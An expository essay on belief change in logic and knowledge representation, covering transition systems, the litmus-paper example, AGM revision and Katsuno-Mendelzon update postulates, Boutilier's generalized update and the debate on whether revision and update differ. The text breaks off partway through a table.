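# How Agents with Mistaken Beliefs Change Them as Actions Occur

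## Actions, states and mistaken beliefs

Belief change under action is a topic in logic and in knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for formal ways to write down what an agent believes and work out what follows. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program. It acts, observes the results, and has to keep its beliefs in step with a world that its own actions alter. The topic draws on two older bodies of theory. Research on reasoning about action, which goes back to a 1969 article by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, concerns what changes and what stays the same when somebody does something. Research on belief revision, whose best-known form dates from a 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, concerns which old beliefs to give up when new information contradicts them. Hunter (2006), in *Belief Change in the Presence of Actions and Observations*,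 wrote that the two are usually combined by adding a mechanism for revising beliefs to a theory of action. Hunter thought this a reasonable start but incomplete, because the right conclusion to draw from an observation often depends on the actions that came before it.

A litmus test shows that dependence in a very simple form. A beaker holds either an acid or a base. An agent dips a piece of white litmus paper into it and then looks at the paper, which turns red in an acid and blue in a base. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, used litmus paper to explain what a test is: an action with a result that the agent can observe directly, where the result depends on a condition that the agent cannot observe. (Moore's formal version starts with blue paper. The white paper comes from later authors.)

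To infer the beaker's contents from the litmus paper, an agent has to know that the test took place, what its outcome was, and how the outcome depends on the contents. Somebody who finds red paper on the table learns nothing about the contents unless they know what happened to the paper earlier, and somebody who watches the paper go in and change colour learns nothing about the contents unless they know how litmus behaves. Moore could have written an axiom that after a litmus test the agent knows whether the liquid is acid. He objected that such an axiom merely stipulates which actions count as tests, and he wanted the inference to follow from general principles about knowledge and action.

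### States and arrows

Three yes-or-no properties describe the litmus problem: whether the paper is red, whether it is blue, and whether the beaker holds an acid. Logicians call a yes-or-no property that actions can change a *fluent*. A *state* assigns true or false to every fluent, so the three fluents Red, Blue and Acid give eight states. A state is usually written as the set of fluents that are true in it. For example, {Red, Acid} is the state with red paper and an acid, and ∅, the empty set, is the state with white paper and a base.

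Much later work relies on the definition of a *transition system* that Gelfond and Lifschitz gave in *Action Languages*. A transition system has a set S of states, a function that gives the value of each fluent in each state, and a set R of triples (s, A, s′) such that s′ is a possible result of performing the action A in the state s. The system forms a graph in which each state is a point and each triple is an arrow from s to s′ labeled A. Hunter and Delgrande (2014), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, use only the pair ⟨S, R⟩ because their states are assignments of truth values, which makes the function unnecessary.

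The litmus problem has one action, *dip*, and the table gives its arrows.

| State before dipping | Paper | Beaker | State after dipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | white | base | {Blue} |
| {Acid} | white | acid | {Red, Acid} |
| {Blue} | blue | base | {Blue} |
| {Red, Acid} | red | acid | {Red, Acid} |
| {Red} | red | base | {Red} |
| {Blue, Acid} | blue | acid | {Blue, Acid} |
| {Red, Blue} | both colours | base | {Red, Blue} |
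| {Red, Blue, Acid} | both colours | acid | {Red, Blue, Acid} |

Only the top two rows show a change of state, and Hunter and Delgrande draw arrows only for those. By convention, an action leaves a state unchanged if nobody has specified its effect there, which amounts to a loop in the graph from the state back to itself. This makes every action possible in every state, so the modeller need not list the conditions under which each action can occur. It also makes the model less realistic. Blue paper stays blue in an acid, unlike real litmus paper, and the last two rows describe paper that no beaker can produce. Neither oddity affects an agent who starts with white paper.

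*Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, shows that modellers can represent the same action in different ways. For example, one modeller might forbid deleting a file that does not exist, while another might allow the action but give it no effect.

An arrow depends only on the state where it starts, not on how the world got there. Systems with this property are *Markovian*. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that this restriction is milder than it looks, since one can always build richer states that record the past. An action has *conditional effects* if what it does varies from state to state. Dipping has them, because the new colour depends on the liquid. Toggling a lamp switch has them too, whereas "switch off the light" always leaves the lamp off.

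Gelfond and Lifschitz call an action *deterministic* in a state if it has at most one possible result there. Hunter and Delgrande call a system deterministic only if each action has exactly one result in every state, as in the litmus system. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give shutting down a computer as an example of a *non-deterministic* action. From "on", the action may lead to "off", or it may fail and leave the computer on, so two arrows with the same label leave the same state. An expert who knows exactly when a shutdown fails could model the same action as deterministic with conditional effects. Moore had made a similar remark in a note, that for practical purposes it does not matter whether one calls an event non-deterministic or says that it is deterministic and nobody knows exactly what situation they are in. In the second description, the uncertainty is in the agent's beliefs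 about the situation rather than in the arrows.

Another useful action is the *null action*, which changes nothing, so its arrow leads from each state back to itself. Moore calls it NIL, and Hunter and Delgrande write it as λ. It lets a formalism treat an observation with no action before it as an ordinary step, in which the agent performs the null action and then observes.

### From white paper to red paper

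An agent seldom knows which state is the actual one, so the formalism represents its beliefs by a *belief state*, the set of all states that it thinks may be the actual one. The agent believes a claim if the claim holds in every state in the set. An agent with a larger set has fewer beliefs. An agent whose belief state contains all eight litmus states has no opinion on any of the three fluents, while an agent with only one state in its belief state has an opinion on all of them. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues require the set to be non-empty, because an agent with no states left would have no picture of the world. They also describe a version in which the belief state is a probability distribution over states.

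An *observation* is also a set of states. It contains all the states that fit what the agent has seen, so it is evidence that the actual state is in the set.

Dipping the litmus paper and looking at it affect beliefs in different ways. An *ontic* action, such as moving a block, turning on a lamp or dipping the paper, changes the world. An *epistemic* action, such as measuring a temperature or querying a database, informs the agent without changing the world. Many everyday actions do both. Someone who flips a light switch and sees the lamp stay dark has changed the position of the switch and learned that the bulb is broken or the power is off. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues note that one can always split such an action, in exactly one way, into a part that only changes the world and a part that only informs. Moore treated the litmus test as one informative action. *Iterated Belief Change*,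 an earlier paper by Hunter and Delgrande, splits it into two belief changes, one after the dipping and one after the looking.

With the test split in this way, the calculation takes three steps. At the start the agent knows that the paper is white and does not know what is in the beaker. Its belief state, for which the usual letter is κ, is

κ = { ∅, {Acid} }.

Now it dips the paper, without looking. It moves each state that it considered possible along the *dip* arrow and collects the results. In symbols,

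κ ⋄ A = { s′ : (s, A, s′) ∈ R for some s in κ },

and for the litmus paper this gives

κ ⋄ dip = { {Blue}, {Red, Acid} }.

The agent now has a new belief that either the paper is blue and the liquid is a base, or the paper is red and the liquid is an acid. The action is purely ontic, so the agent has learned nothing from outside and could have predicted this belief before touching the beaker.

The agent then looks and sees that the paper is red. The observation contains the four states in which Red is true: {Red}, {Red, Acid}, {Red, Blue} and {Red, Blue, Acid}. Of these, only {Red, Acid} is also in κ ⋄ dip, so the agent keeps only that state and believes that the beaker holds an acid. It also believes that the beaker held an acid before the dipping, because {Acid} is the only one of the two states it began with that leads to {Red, Acid}. Logicians call the change after dipping *update* and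 the change after looking *revision*, and each has its own rationality postulates.

The model also gives the right result for Moore's visitor, who finds the paper on the table. The visitor doesn't know what the paper was like before or what happened to it, and so starts from all eight states. Seeing that the paper is red leaves the same four states, two with an acid and two with a base, so the visitor still can't tell which it is. Even being told that somebody dipped the paper would not settle the question in this model, because the paper might have been red already.

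### How a belief state can miss the truth

An agent that thinks the beaker may hold either liquid is ignorant but not wrong, because its belief state contains the actual state along with another one. A *mistaken belief* here is a belief state that does not contain the actual state. Moore's theory could not represent mistaken beliefs because it deals with knowledge, and one of its axioms makes everything an agent knows true.

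An agent whose initial beliefs are correct can keep them correct by following the procedure above. Suppose that the actual state s is in the belief state κ and that the agent performs A, which moves the world along some A-arrow from s to a state s′. Since κ ⋄ A contains the end of every A-arrow that leaves a state in κ, it contains s′. If the agent then makes an accurate observation, that observation also contains s′, so s′ remains after the two are compared. The same reasoning applies to each later action.

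So a mistake must come from outside. The argument relied on accurate observations and on a transition system that gives the true effects of every action, and either can be wrong. Hunter gives the example of John, who thinks he turned off his headlights when he parked at work and later hears from someone that they are still on. Either John failed to turn them off or his informant is wrong. Hunter and Delgrande assume at the outset that every action has its specified effect and that the world changes only through actions. Under these assumptions, two sources of error remain besides faulty observation. The agent may have started with a wrong belief, or an action may have occurred that the agent did not notice. Researchers call an action or event *exogenous* if the agent did not bring it about. Nature or another agent may cause it.

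Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, drew the same line: some beliefs were mistaken from the start, perhaps because the agent adopted them by default, and others were correct once and became inaccurate when the world moved on. Boutilier also gave the litmus problem the twist that makes it hard. Suppose that the agent is sure the beaker holds an acid, so that its belief state is { {Acid} }. It dips the paper and expects red:

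{ {Acid} } ⋄ dip = { {Red, Acid} }.

The agent then sees that the paper is blue. Its belief state contains no state in which Blue is true, so the method that worked a moment ago leaves it with an empty belief state.

Either source of error can produce this experience. The beaker may have held a base all along, or it may have held an acid, as the agent believed, until somebody switched the contents while the agent wasn't looking. The agent's initial beliefs, its action and the colour it sees are the same in both cases, but the belief it ought to give up is different. The transition system does not determine which explanation is better, so the agent also needs some view of which states and which events are more plausible than others.

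A mistake does not always come to light so quickly. If the agent in Boutilier's example hears only that the paper has changed colour, the state {Red, Acid} fits the report, so the agent still believes that there is acid, and the report seems to support this belief. Later actions can leave an agent mistaken or correct the mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks that a lamp is on and toggles the switch will then wrongly think that it is off. If the same person instead performs "switch off the light", they will correctly believe that the lamp is off, whether or not it was on before.

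Hunter compares the general situation to a scientific experiment, in which a researcher has a hypothesis, does something and then looks at the result. The formal problem is a longer version of the same thing:

(initial beliefs) · (action) · (observation) · … · (action) · (observation).

The obvious way to work out what the agent should believe at the end is to take the events one at a time, moving the belief state along the arrows after each action and keeping only the states that fit each observation. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call one round of this *filtering*. The procedure gives the right answer if the agent's beliefs always include the actual state, but it gives no answer once an observation rules out every state the agent still considers possible. Hunter and Delgrande concentrate on errors in the initial beliefs because they model a single agent who knows which actions have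 taken place. If such an agent dips the paper expecting red and sees blue, something it believed before dipping the paper was false.

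## Revising beliefs and updating them

If an agent was certain that a solution was acidic and the litmus paper turns blue, none of the states it considered possible remain, so it must adopt a state it had ruled out. Belief revision theory addresses this choice in the simplest case, where the world has not changed and the agent learns that it was wrong.

Choosing which beliefs to give up is hard even when no actions occur. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. This person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. If compatriots are people born in the same country, the person must give up at least one of the three beliefs, and logic alone does not determine which.

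### The AGM postulates

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson listed conditions that any rational way to revise beliefs should meet, now known as the AGM postulates. Formulas are statements built from fluents with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"). A belief set K contains every formula that the agent believes, including everything that follows logically from its other beliefs. The *expansion* K + φ is the result of adding φ and all the resulting consequences to K, without removing anything. The *revision* K * φ is the new belief set after the agent learns φ.

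| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| AGM1 | K * φ is deductively closed | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| AGM2 | φ ∈ K * φ | The agent accepts the new information. |
| AGM3 | K * φ ⊆ K + φ | The agent adopts nothing beyond φ, its old beliefs and their joint consequences. |
| AGM4 | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K + φ ⊆ K * φ | If the agent did not believe that φ was false, it keeps all its old beliefs. |
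| AGM5 | K * φ contains every formula if and only if φ is a contradiction | The new beliefs are consistent unless φ contradicts itself. |
| AGM6 | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then K * φ = K * ψ | The wording of the information makes no difference. |
| AGM7 | K * (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K * φ) + ψ | Learning φ and ψ together yields no belief that the agent would not get by revising by φ and then adding ψ. |
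| AGM8 | If ¬ψ ∉ K * φ, then (K * φ) + ψ ⊆ K * (φ ∧ ψ) | The reverse holds too, provided that revising by φ leaves ψ possible. |

With finitely many fluents, the postulates translate easily into the language of states. The belief set becomes a belief state κ, the formula φ becomes an observation α, and β stands for a further observation. AGM1 and AGM6 then hold automatically, and the other six amount to four conditions:

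- κ * α lies inside α.
- κ * α is non-empty whenever α is.
- If κ and α overlap, then κ * α = κ ∩ α.
- If κ * α and β overlap, then κ * (α ∩ β) = (κ * α) ∩ β.

The condition on overlap determines what an agent should conclude from the litmus test if it began with no opinion about the liquid. After the dip, its belief state is { {Blue}, {Red, Acid} }, and it then sees that the paper is red. Hunter and Delgrande point out that every operator satisfying the AGM postulates must give { {Red, Acid} }.

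The postulates constrain revision very little when κ and α do not overlap. An agent could respond to every contradiction by dropping all its old beliefs and believing only the new information, and it would still satisfy all eight. Few people would call this sensible, since someone who thought Massaguassú was outside Brazil and learned otherwise would lose their opinions about everything else too.

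### Choosing the most plausible states

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, two computer scientists, proved a theorem that gives a clearer picture of what the postulates allow. (The philosopher Adam Grove had published a similar result in 1988.) Suppose that the agent ranks all states from most to least plausible. Ties are allowed, but any two states must be comparable. Suppose also that the top level of the ranking is exactly the belief state κ. Write ≤κ for such a *plausibility ordering*, and min(α, ≤κ) for the most plausible states in α. The theorem is that an operator satisfies the AGM postulates if and only if every belief state κ has an ordering of this kind such that, for every observation α,

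κ * α = min(α, ≤κ).

One direction is easy to check. An agent that picks the most plausible states in α accepts the observation and never ends up with an empty belief state. If κ and α overlap, it picks exactly the overlap, since every state in κ is more plausible than every state outside it. The other direction requires recovering an ordering from an operator. For any two states s and t, s counts as at least as plausible as t if κ * {s, t} contains s. AGM7 and AGM8 guarantee that these comparisons form one ordering, and that the operator always picks the most plausible states in any larger observation.

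Boutilier illustrates the idea with someone who believes her book and her glasses are both on the patio. He uses a *ranking function*, which gives each state a whole number, with lower numbers for more plausible states. The state with both items on the patio has rank 0, the state with both inside has rank 1, and the two states with the items in different places have rank 2, because she is fairly sure she left them together. If she learns that the book is inside, the most plausible remaining state has the glasses inside too, so she changes her mind about the glasses without hearing anything about them.

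The postulates do not determine where the ordering comes from. One way to get it is to measure how far states are from one another, as Hunter and Delgrande did in their 2005 paper, using an operator from earlier work by Delgrande. They add to the transition system a *metric* d, which gives each pair of states a distance. The distance is zero only between a state and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state never makes it shorter. The revised belief state contains the states in α that are closest to some state in κ:

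κ * α = { s ∈ α : for some t in κ, d(s, t) ≤ d(s′, t′) for all s′ in α and t′ in κ }.

The usual choice for d is the *Hamming distance*, the number of fluents on which two states differ. Let the fluents in the patio example be BookIn, GlassesIn and a new one, Locked, which means that the patio door is locked. The woman believes that the book and glasses are outside and has no opinion about the door, so κ = { ∅, {Locked} }. She then learns that the book is inside, which is true in four states.

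| State in the observation | Distance from ∅ | Distance from {Locked} | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {BookIn} | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| {BookIn, Locked} | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| {BookIn, GlassesIn} | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| {BookIn, GlassesIn, Locked} | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The result is { {BookIn}, {BookIn, Locked} }. She now believes that the book is inside and the glasses are still on the patio, and she still has no opinion about the door. This operator satisfies the AGM postulates, because ranking each state by its distance from the nearest believed state puts exactly κ at the top. But for the glasses, it gives a different answer from Boutilier's ranking. Hamming distance counts each fluent separately, so it cannot reflect that the book and the glasses tend to be in the same place. Both answers are rational by the standard of the postulates, and they correspond to different beliefs the woman could have about her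 own habits.

The theorem also does not constrain how the ordering for one belief state relates to the ordering for another, a gap that later postulates for repeated revision are meant to fill.

### A book, a magazine and a robot

Katsuno and Mendelzon did not think the AGM postulates suit every change of belief. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), they distinguished revision, which handles new information about a static world, from update, which brings beliefs up to date when the world changes. Most changes to databases are updates. For example, raising an employee's salary by 5% does not mean the old figure was wrong.

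Their best-known example concerns a room with a book and a magazine in it. Exactly one of the two is on the floor, and the agent does not know which:

κ = { {Book}, {Magazine} }.

The new information is that the book is on the floor, which is true in two states:

α = { {Book}, {Book, Magazine} }.

Suppose somebody looks into the room and reports that the book is on the floor. Nothing has moved, so this is a case for revision. The only state in both κ and α is {Book}, so the agent concludes that the magazine is not on the floor.

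Now suppose instead that a robot goes in with orders to put the book on the floor. If the book was there already, the robot leaves things as they are. If the magazine was there, both are on the floor now. The agent should therefore treat its two states separately and replace each by the nearest state in α. {Book} stays as it is. {Magazine} becomes {Book, Magazine}, at distance 1, rather than {Book}, at distance 2. The result is

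κ ⋄ α = { {Book}, {Book, Magazine} },

and the agent has no opinion about the magazine. That seems right, since sending in a robot provides no evidence about where the magazine was. It also violates AGM4. The information that the book is on the floor was compatible with everything the agent believed, so AGM4 would have it keep the belief that the two items are not both on the floor.

### The update postulates

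Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed eight postulates for update. They represent all the agent's beliefs by a single formula B. In the table below, ⊨ means "entails", ≡ means "is equivalent to", and a formula is complete if it is true in exactly one state.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | B ⋄ φ ⊨ φ | After the update, the agent believes φ. |
| U2 | If B ⊨ φ, then B ⋄ φ ≡ B | If the agent already believed φ, nothing changes. |
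| U3 | If B and φ are satisfiable, so is B ⋄ φ | Consistent beliefs and consistent information give a consistent result. |
| U4 | If B ≡ B′ and φ ≡ φ′, then B ⋄ φ ≡ B′ ⋄ φ′ | Wording makes no difference. |
| U5 | (B ⋄ φ) ∧ ψ ⊨ B ⋄ (φ ∧ ψ) | Any result of updating by φ in which ψ happens to be true is also a result of updating by both. |
| U6 | If B ⋄ φ ⊨ ψ and B ⋄ ψ ⊨ φ, then B ⋄ φ ≡ B ⋄ ψ | If each update brings about the other's information, the two have the same result. |
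| U7 | If B is complete, then (B ⋄ φ) ∧ (B ⋄ ψ) ⊨ B ⋄ (φ ∨ ψ) | From a single state, any outcome of both updates is an outcome of updating by "φ or ψ". |
| U8 | (B ∨ B′) ⋄ φ ≡ (B ⋄ φ) ∨ (B′ ⋄ φ) | The agent updates each possibility separately. |

The robot example depends on two of these postulates, U2 and U8. U2 guarantees that the agent keeps its old beliefs only if it already believed the new information, whereas AGM4 guarantees this whenever the agent considers the new information possible. U8 requires the agent to update {Book} and {Magazine} separately. Revision and update also differ when the agent's beliefs are contradictory. Revision by a consistent formula restores consistency, but update does not, because the agent has no possible states to update.

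The postulates again correspond to plausibility orderings, but now every state s has its own ordering ≤s, with s alone at the top. The ordering ranks the ways in which the world might change from s. Updating collects the best results for each believed state:

κ ⋄ α = the union of min(α, ≤s) for all s in κ.

These orderings may leave some pairs of states incomparable. Katsuno and Mendelzon also described a stronger version of update in which every pair is comparable. It replaces U6 and U7 with the postulate U9, which requires that, when B is complete, if updating by φ leaves ψ possible, then updating by φ ∧ ψ preserves everything the agent would believe after updating by φ.

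The orderings need not follow Hamming distance. In another of Boutilier's examples, a woman believes that her book is on the patio and that both the book and the grass are dry. She notices that the grass is wet. Wetting only the grass would be a smaller change than wetting both, but rain is the most likely cause of wet grass and would soak the book too, so the most plausible change from the state she believes in leaves both wet.

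### Updating by an action

Hunter and Delgrande update beliefs by an action instead of a formula, moving each believed state along the action's arrows, as in the litmus calculation. The robot example works the same way. Its action leads from {Magazine} to {Book, Magazine} and leaves {Book} unchanged.

Their reason is that actions often have conditional effects, which are hard to capture in a formula. If the agent with white paper and an unknown liquid updates by the colour it sees, red, then under Hamming distance ∅ becomes {Red} and {Acid} becomes {Red, Acid}, so the agent still does not know what is in the beaker. It could instead update by "the paper is red or blue", without looking. Then ∅ leads to {Red} and {Blue}, while {Acid} leads to {Red, Acid} and {Blue, Acid}. The colour no longer depends on the contents, so looking at the paper afterwards will not help.

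A better formula would be "if acid then red, and if not acid then blue". This gives the right result for white paper. But if the paper was already blue and the liquid is an acid, two nearest states satisfy the formula, each at distance 1. In one, the paper is both red and blue. In the other, the paper is unchanged and the acid has turned into a base. The formula describes how colour and contents must match, but it doesn't specify which of them the dipping affects, as the arrows in a transition system do.

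Updating by formulas is still possible as a special case. In the 2005 paper, Hunter and Delgrande construct a transition system with an action A_φ for every φ that is a conjunction of fluents and negated fluents, such as "Book and not Magazine". The action leads from s to s′ if φ is true in s′ and the two states agree on every fluent that φ does not mention. Hunter and Delgrande state that the resulting update operator satisfies the Katsuno and Mendelzon postulates. The result covers only these conjunctions, so it does not extend to "the book or the magazine is on the floor".

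In *Belief Update Revisited*, Lang (2007) argued that updating by φ is the same as progression by a particular action, "make φ true". *Progression* is the standard term in reasoning about action for working out what an agent should believe after an action, given what it believed before. The argument rests on U8, which requires the agent to update each possible state separately and then collect the results. Its final beliefs then depend only on its initial beliefs and on where the action leads from each state, which is also the definition of progression. Lang compares updating to sending out a robot that has orders to make φ true by certain rules and that never reports back. Lang writes that "what you foresee is what you get", because the agent could have worked out the result before the robot left.

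Lang proves that an action corresponds to some formula and some update operator satisfying all eight postulates if and only if the action is possible in every state and performing it again always leaves its results unchanged. A lamp that is either on or off has nine actions that are possible in both states, counting non-deterministic ones, since each state may lead to on, off or either. Only three of them meet Lang's conditions: switching the lamp on, switching it off and doing nothing. Toggling does not, because a second toggle undoes the first, and neither does pressing a switch that may or may not work. Transition systems therefore cover ordinary actions that the update postulates exclude.

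Dipping the litmus paper meets the conditions. The formula is "the paper is red or blue", and the orderings must rank {Blue} first among coloured states relative to ∅, and {Red, Acid} first relative to {Acid}. The modeller must therefore build the action's transitions into the orderings, and the formula adds little.

Lang also applied update in reverse, to infer the earlier state from the later one. Suppose someone is told to make sure that the book or the magazine is on the floor, does so with as little change as possible, and the book is now on the floor. Then either the book was already there or neither item was. The magazine cannot have been there alone, because then the person would have left the book where it was.

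### Objections to update

Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared ten update operations from the literature with the postulates. They found that most of the operations violated most of the postulates, and argued that, with one exception, the violated postulates were undesirable. Lang, who discusses their work, considers U1, U3 and U8 uncontroversial, and U4 somewhat less so. He finds U5, U6 and U7 much more doubtful because they are specific to the idea that the world changes as little as possible.

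Minimal change can go wrong when an order contains "or". Suppose that neither item is on the floor and the order is to put the book or the magazine there. Minimal change gives two outcomes, one with only the book on the floor and one with only the magazine, so the agent becomes certain that they are not both there, although the order does not rule that out. Herzig and Rifi argue that an update should not make "or" exclusive. In *Deriving Properties of Belief Update from Theories of Action (II)*, Del Val and Shoham (1993) obtained update from a general theory of action and found several ways to relax it, each reasonable in some circumstances and each corresponding to one postulate. They concluded that some reasonable update operators fall outside Katsuno and Mendelzon's family.

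Boutilier objected to U2 because it assumes that nothing changes without evidence of change. Someone who leaves a kettle on a lit stove and later sees that it is still there has seen only what they already believed, but should now believe that the water is hotter than before.

A more serious objection concerns observations. Under U8, the agent with the unknown liquid has to update both its states by the colour it sees. If it sees blue, it must keep a state in which the liquid was an acid and something extraordinary happened, such as a failed test or somebody switching the contents. It cannot drop that state, because U3 requires updating "acid" by "blue" to give a consistent result.

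Lang makes the same point with an office. An agent believes that exactly one of Alice and Bob is in, and then sees Bob leave. Alice was therefore not there, and the office is now empty. But update turns {Bob} into ∅ and leaves {Alice} unchanged, so the agent does not know whether Alice is in. To conclude that the office is empty, the agent would have to eliminate {Alice} as a description of the past, which is forbidden when each possible state is updated separately. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, likewise found that update rests on strong assumptions, including that new information never corrects beliefs about the past.

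Lang replies that these examples misuse update, because the formula in an update describes the effect of an action, not an observation. An agent who has ordered somebody to remove Bob from the office if he is there is right to update by "Bob is not in the office", and this agent does not learn whether Alice is in. On this view U8 is harmless, but update on its own covers much less than descriptions such as "belief change in a changing world" suggest.

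Lang adds that revision applies more widely than its usual description suggests, because it requires a static language rather than a static world. If each fluent is dated, an agent can revise its beliefs about Monday using what it hears on Wednesday. Suppose that on Monday Alice heads the computer science lab and Bob the maths lab. On Tuesday the agent hears that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now heads the maths lab. If the agent revises its beliefs using dated fluents, it concludes that Bob resigned and Alice still heads her lab. If it updates twice instead, it is left unsure whether Alice still heads her lab.

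### Boutilier's generalized update

Boutilier instead changed the operator so that it could handle observations. In *generalized update*, the agent ranks states by their initial plausibility, and also ranks the events that might occur in each state and the possible outcomes of each event. The rank of a transition from s through an event e to s′ is the sum of these three ranks, much as one would multiply probabilities. After an observation, the agent considers the transitions that end in a state fitting the observation, and believes that one of those with the lowest rank took place.

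In Boutilier's main example, a woman believes her book is on the patio (rank 0), but it may be inside (rank 1). Everything is dry at the start. Most likely nothing happens (rank 0), but it may rain (rank 1) or the sprinkler may come on (rank 2). Each event has only one outcome, and only rain can wet a book on the patio.

| Book | Event | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| patio | nothing | 0 | dry grass, dry book |
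| inside | nothing | 1 | dry grass, dry book |
| patio | rain | 1 | wet grass, wet book |
| patio | sprinkler | 2 | wet grass, dry book |
| inside | rain | 2 | wet grass, dry book |
| inside | sprinkler | 3 | wet grass, dry book |

If she sees only that the grass is wet, the best explanation, with a sum of 1, is that it rained on her book, and she believes this. If she also learns that the book is dry, two explanations tie at 2. Either the sprinkler came on or the book was inside all along, so she no longer knows where it is. If the sprinkler had been less plausible, with rank 3, she would have concluded that the book was inside. So observing the grass and the book after the event can change her belief about where the book was before it.

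A version of the litmus test shows why ranking outcomes by plausibility is useful. The beaker almost certainly holds an acid or a base, but there is a slight chance that it holds kryptonite, which turns the paper green. The paper also turns green if the test fails. An agent that sees green will keep believing that the beaker holds an acid or a base if it ranks a failed test as more plausible than kryptonite, and will believe in kryptonite if it ranks kryptonite higher.

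Generalized update needs further assumptions to satisfy all the update postulates. U2 holds if the most plausible event in every state is that nothing happens, and U3 holds if every consistent observation has some explanation, however implausible. If the null event is the only possible event, the operator satisfies the AGM postulates, which makes precise the common idea that revision suits a static world. However, the modeller has to supply many more numbers, and the conclusions depend on them, as in the sprinkler example.

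### How different are revision and update?

Not everyone accepts that revision and update are two kinds of belief change. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno 2024) gives one semantics for both. Besides a belief state, it has a *selection function* f, which for each state s and observation α picks out the states closest to s among those where α holds. The agent's new belief state is the union of f(s, α) for every state s in the old belief state. So the agent comes to believe a claim exactly when it already believed that the claim would hold if α did.

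Bonanno illustrates this with two rooms, A and B, each with a light that comes on when something moves. The agent believes the lights are both on or both off. If a camera shows that B's light is on and nobody has entered either room, the agent should conclude that both lights are on. If the agent instead sees a robot enter room B, it should believe only that B's light is on. The two cases differ only in the value of f for the state with both lights off. In the camera case, f selects the state with both lights on, and in the robot case, it selects the state with only B's light on.

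In *The logic of KM belief update …* (2026), Bonanno translates both sets of postulates into a modal logic with operators for belief, conditionals and necessity. He proves that every axiom for update is a theorem of the logic for revision. With the stronger form of update, the two logics differ by only one axiom, which concerns only information that the agent did not previously believe to be false. Bonanno concludes that there is "no conceptual difference between the two notions". Pavlos Peppas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 1996 for a fixed set of beliefs.

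The proofs show that any revision of a given belief set also counts formally as an update of it. But this seems to depend on leaving the meaning of "closest" open. Getting the camera's answer requires counting "both on" as closer to "both off" than "only B on" is. That makes sense if closeness measures what the agent would find most plausible, but not much sense if it measures how easily a world could change. Lang, following Peppas and colleagues, says that closeness should mean ease of change in update and plausibility in revision. So an agent still needs to know which kind of situation it is in, even if both kinds fit the same axioms.

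Other recent work keeps the traditional distinction between update and revision. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) presents it as standard to use update for reports that the world has changed and revision for evidence that an earlier description of an unchanged world was wrong. Almeida and Casals name expansion, contraction (giving up a belief) and revision as the three fundamental operations of their field, leaving out update.

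In Bonanno's result, the one axiom that separates revision from the stronger form of update does not apply when an observation contradicts what the agent believed. If the agent was certain that the paper would be red and sees blue, its belief state contains a single state, and both operations choose the best blue state under one ordering. They then differ only in whether that ordering ranks ways the world could have changed or ways the agent could have been wrong.

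## Why an observation can overturn earlier beliefs

An agent can act on a false belief for a long time before anything contradicts it. By then its actions may have changed the facts the belief was about, so it has to account for those changes when it works out what it got wrong.

### What actions do to a mistake

Hunter introduces transition systems with a small world that contains a lamp and a door, where the only action is to toggle the lamp switch. Suppose the lamp is off and the door is closed, so the actual state is ∅, but the agent thinks the lamp is on. The table shows what happens to this mistaken belief after a toggle and after a different action, "switch the lamp on". The last row returns to the litmus problem, where the paper is white and the agent is sure the beaker holds an acid, but it actually holds a base.

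| Action | Actual state | Believed state | Fluents the agent has wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| toggle | ∅ → {Lamp} | {Lamp} → ∅ | 1 → 1 |
| switch on | ∅ → {Lamp} | {Lamp} → {Lamp} | 1 → 0 |
| dip | ∅ → {Blue} | {Acid} → {Red, Acid} | 1 → 3 |

As in the earlier lamp example, toggling the lamp preserves a mistake about whether it is on, and switching it on removes the mistake. Neither action would affect a mistake about the door. Dipping turns one mistake into three, because its effect depends on what is in the beaker and the agent predicts that effect from a false belief about the contents.

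If every action has exactly one result, an action removes a mistake only when it leads to the same state from both the actual state and some believed state. Toggling never does this, since it takes different states to different states. Dipping sometimes does, as when an agent rightly thinks the beaker holds a base but doesn't realise the paper is already blue. After the dip, the agent is right about everything.

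An agent can discover a mistake when it spreads to something the agent can see. The agent cannot see what is in the beaker, but it can see the paper, so dipping the paper can expose a mistaken belief about the beaker's contents. In Boutilier's everyday example, a warehouse controller believes, based on yesterday's forecast, that it is snowing on Route 1 and expects several trucks to be late. One of them arrives on time. Either it got through the snow quickly or there was no snow. If the second explanation is more plausible, the controller should drop the belief about the snow and expect the other trucks on time too. Correcting old beliefs therefore matters even if nobody cares about the past for its own sake.

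### Paper that stays white

To show that an agent cannot always make such corrections by updating and revising in turn, Hunter and Delgrande extend the litmus problem. The paper may now be plain white paper. A fourth fluent, Litmus, is true if it is litmus paper, which makes sixteen states. Dipping changes only two of them:

{Litmus} → {Litmus, Blue}

{Litmus, Acid} → {Litmus, Red, Acid}

The other fourteen stay as they are, including ∅ and {Acid}, in which the paper is plain and white.

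The agent believes that it is holding white litmus paper and has no opinion about the beaker, so

κ = { {Litmus}, {Litmus, Acid} }.

It dips the paper and updates its beliefs:

κ ⋄ dip = { {Litmus, Blue}, {Litmus, Red, Acid} }.

The agent then looks and sees that the paper is still white. The observation α contains the four states with white paper, none of which is in κ ⋄ dip. If the agent simply revises κ ⋄ dip by α, using Hamming distance, it compares these four states.

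| State with white paper | Distance from {Litmus, Blue} | Distance from {Litmus, Red, Acid} | Smaller distance |
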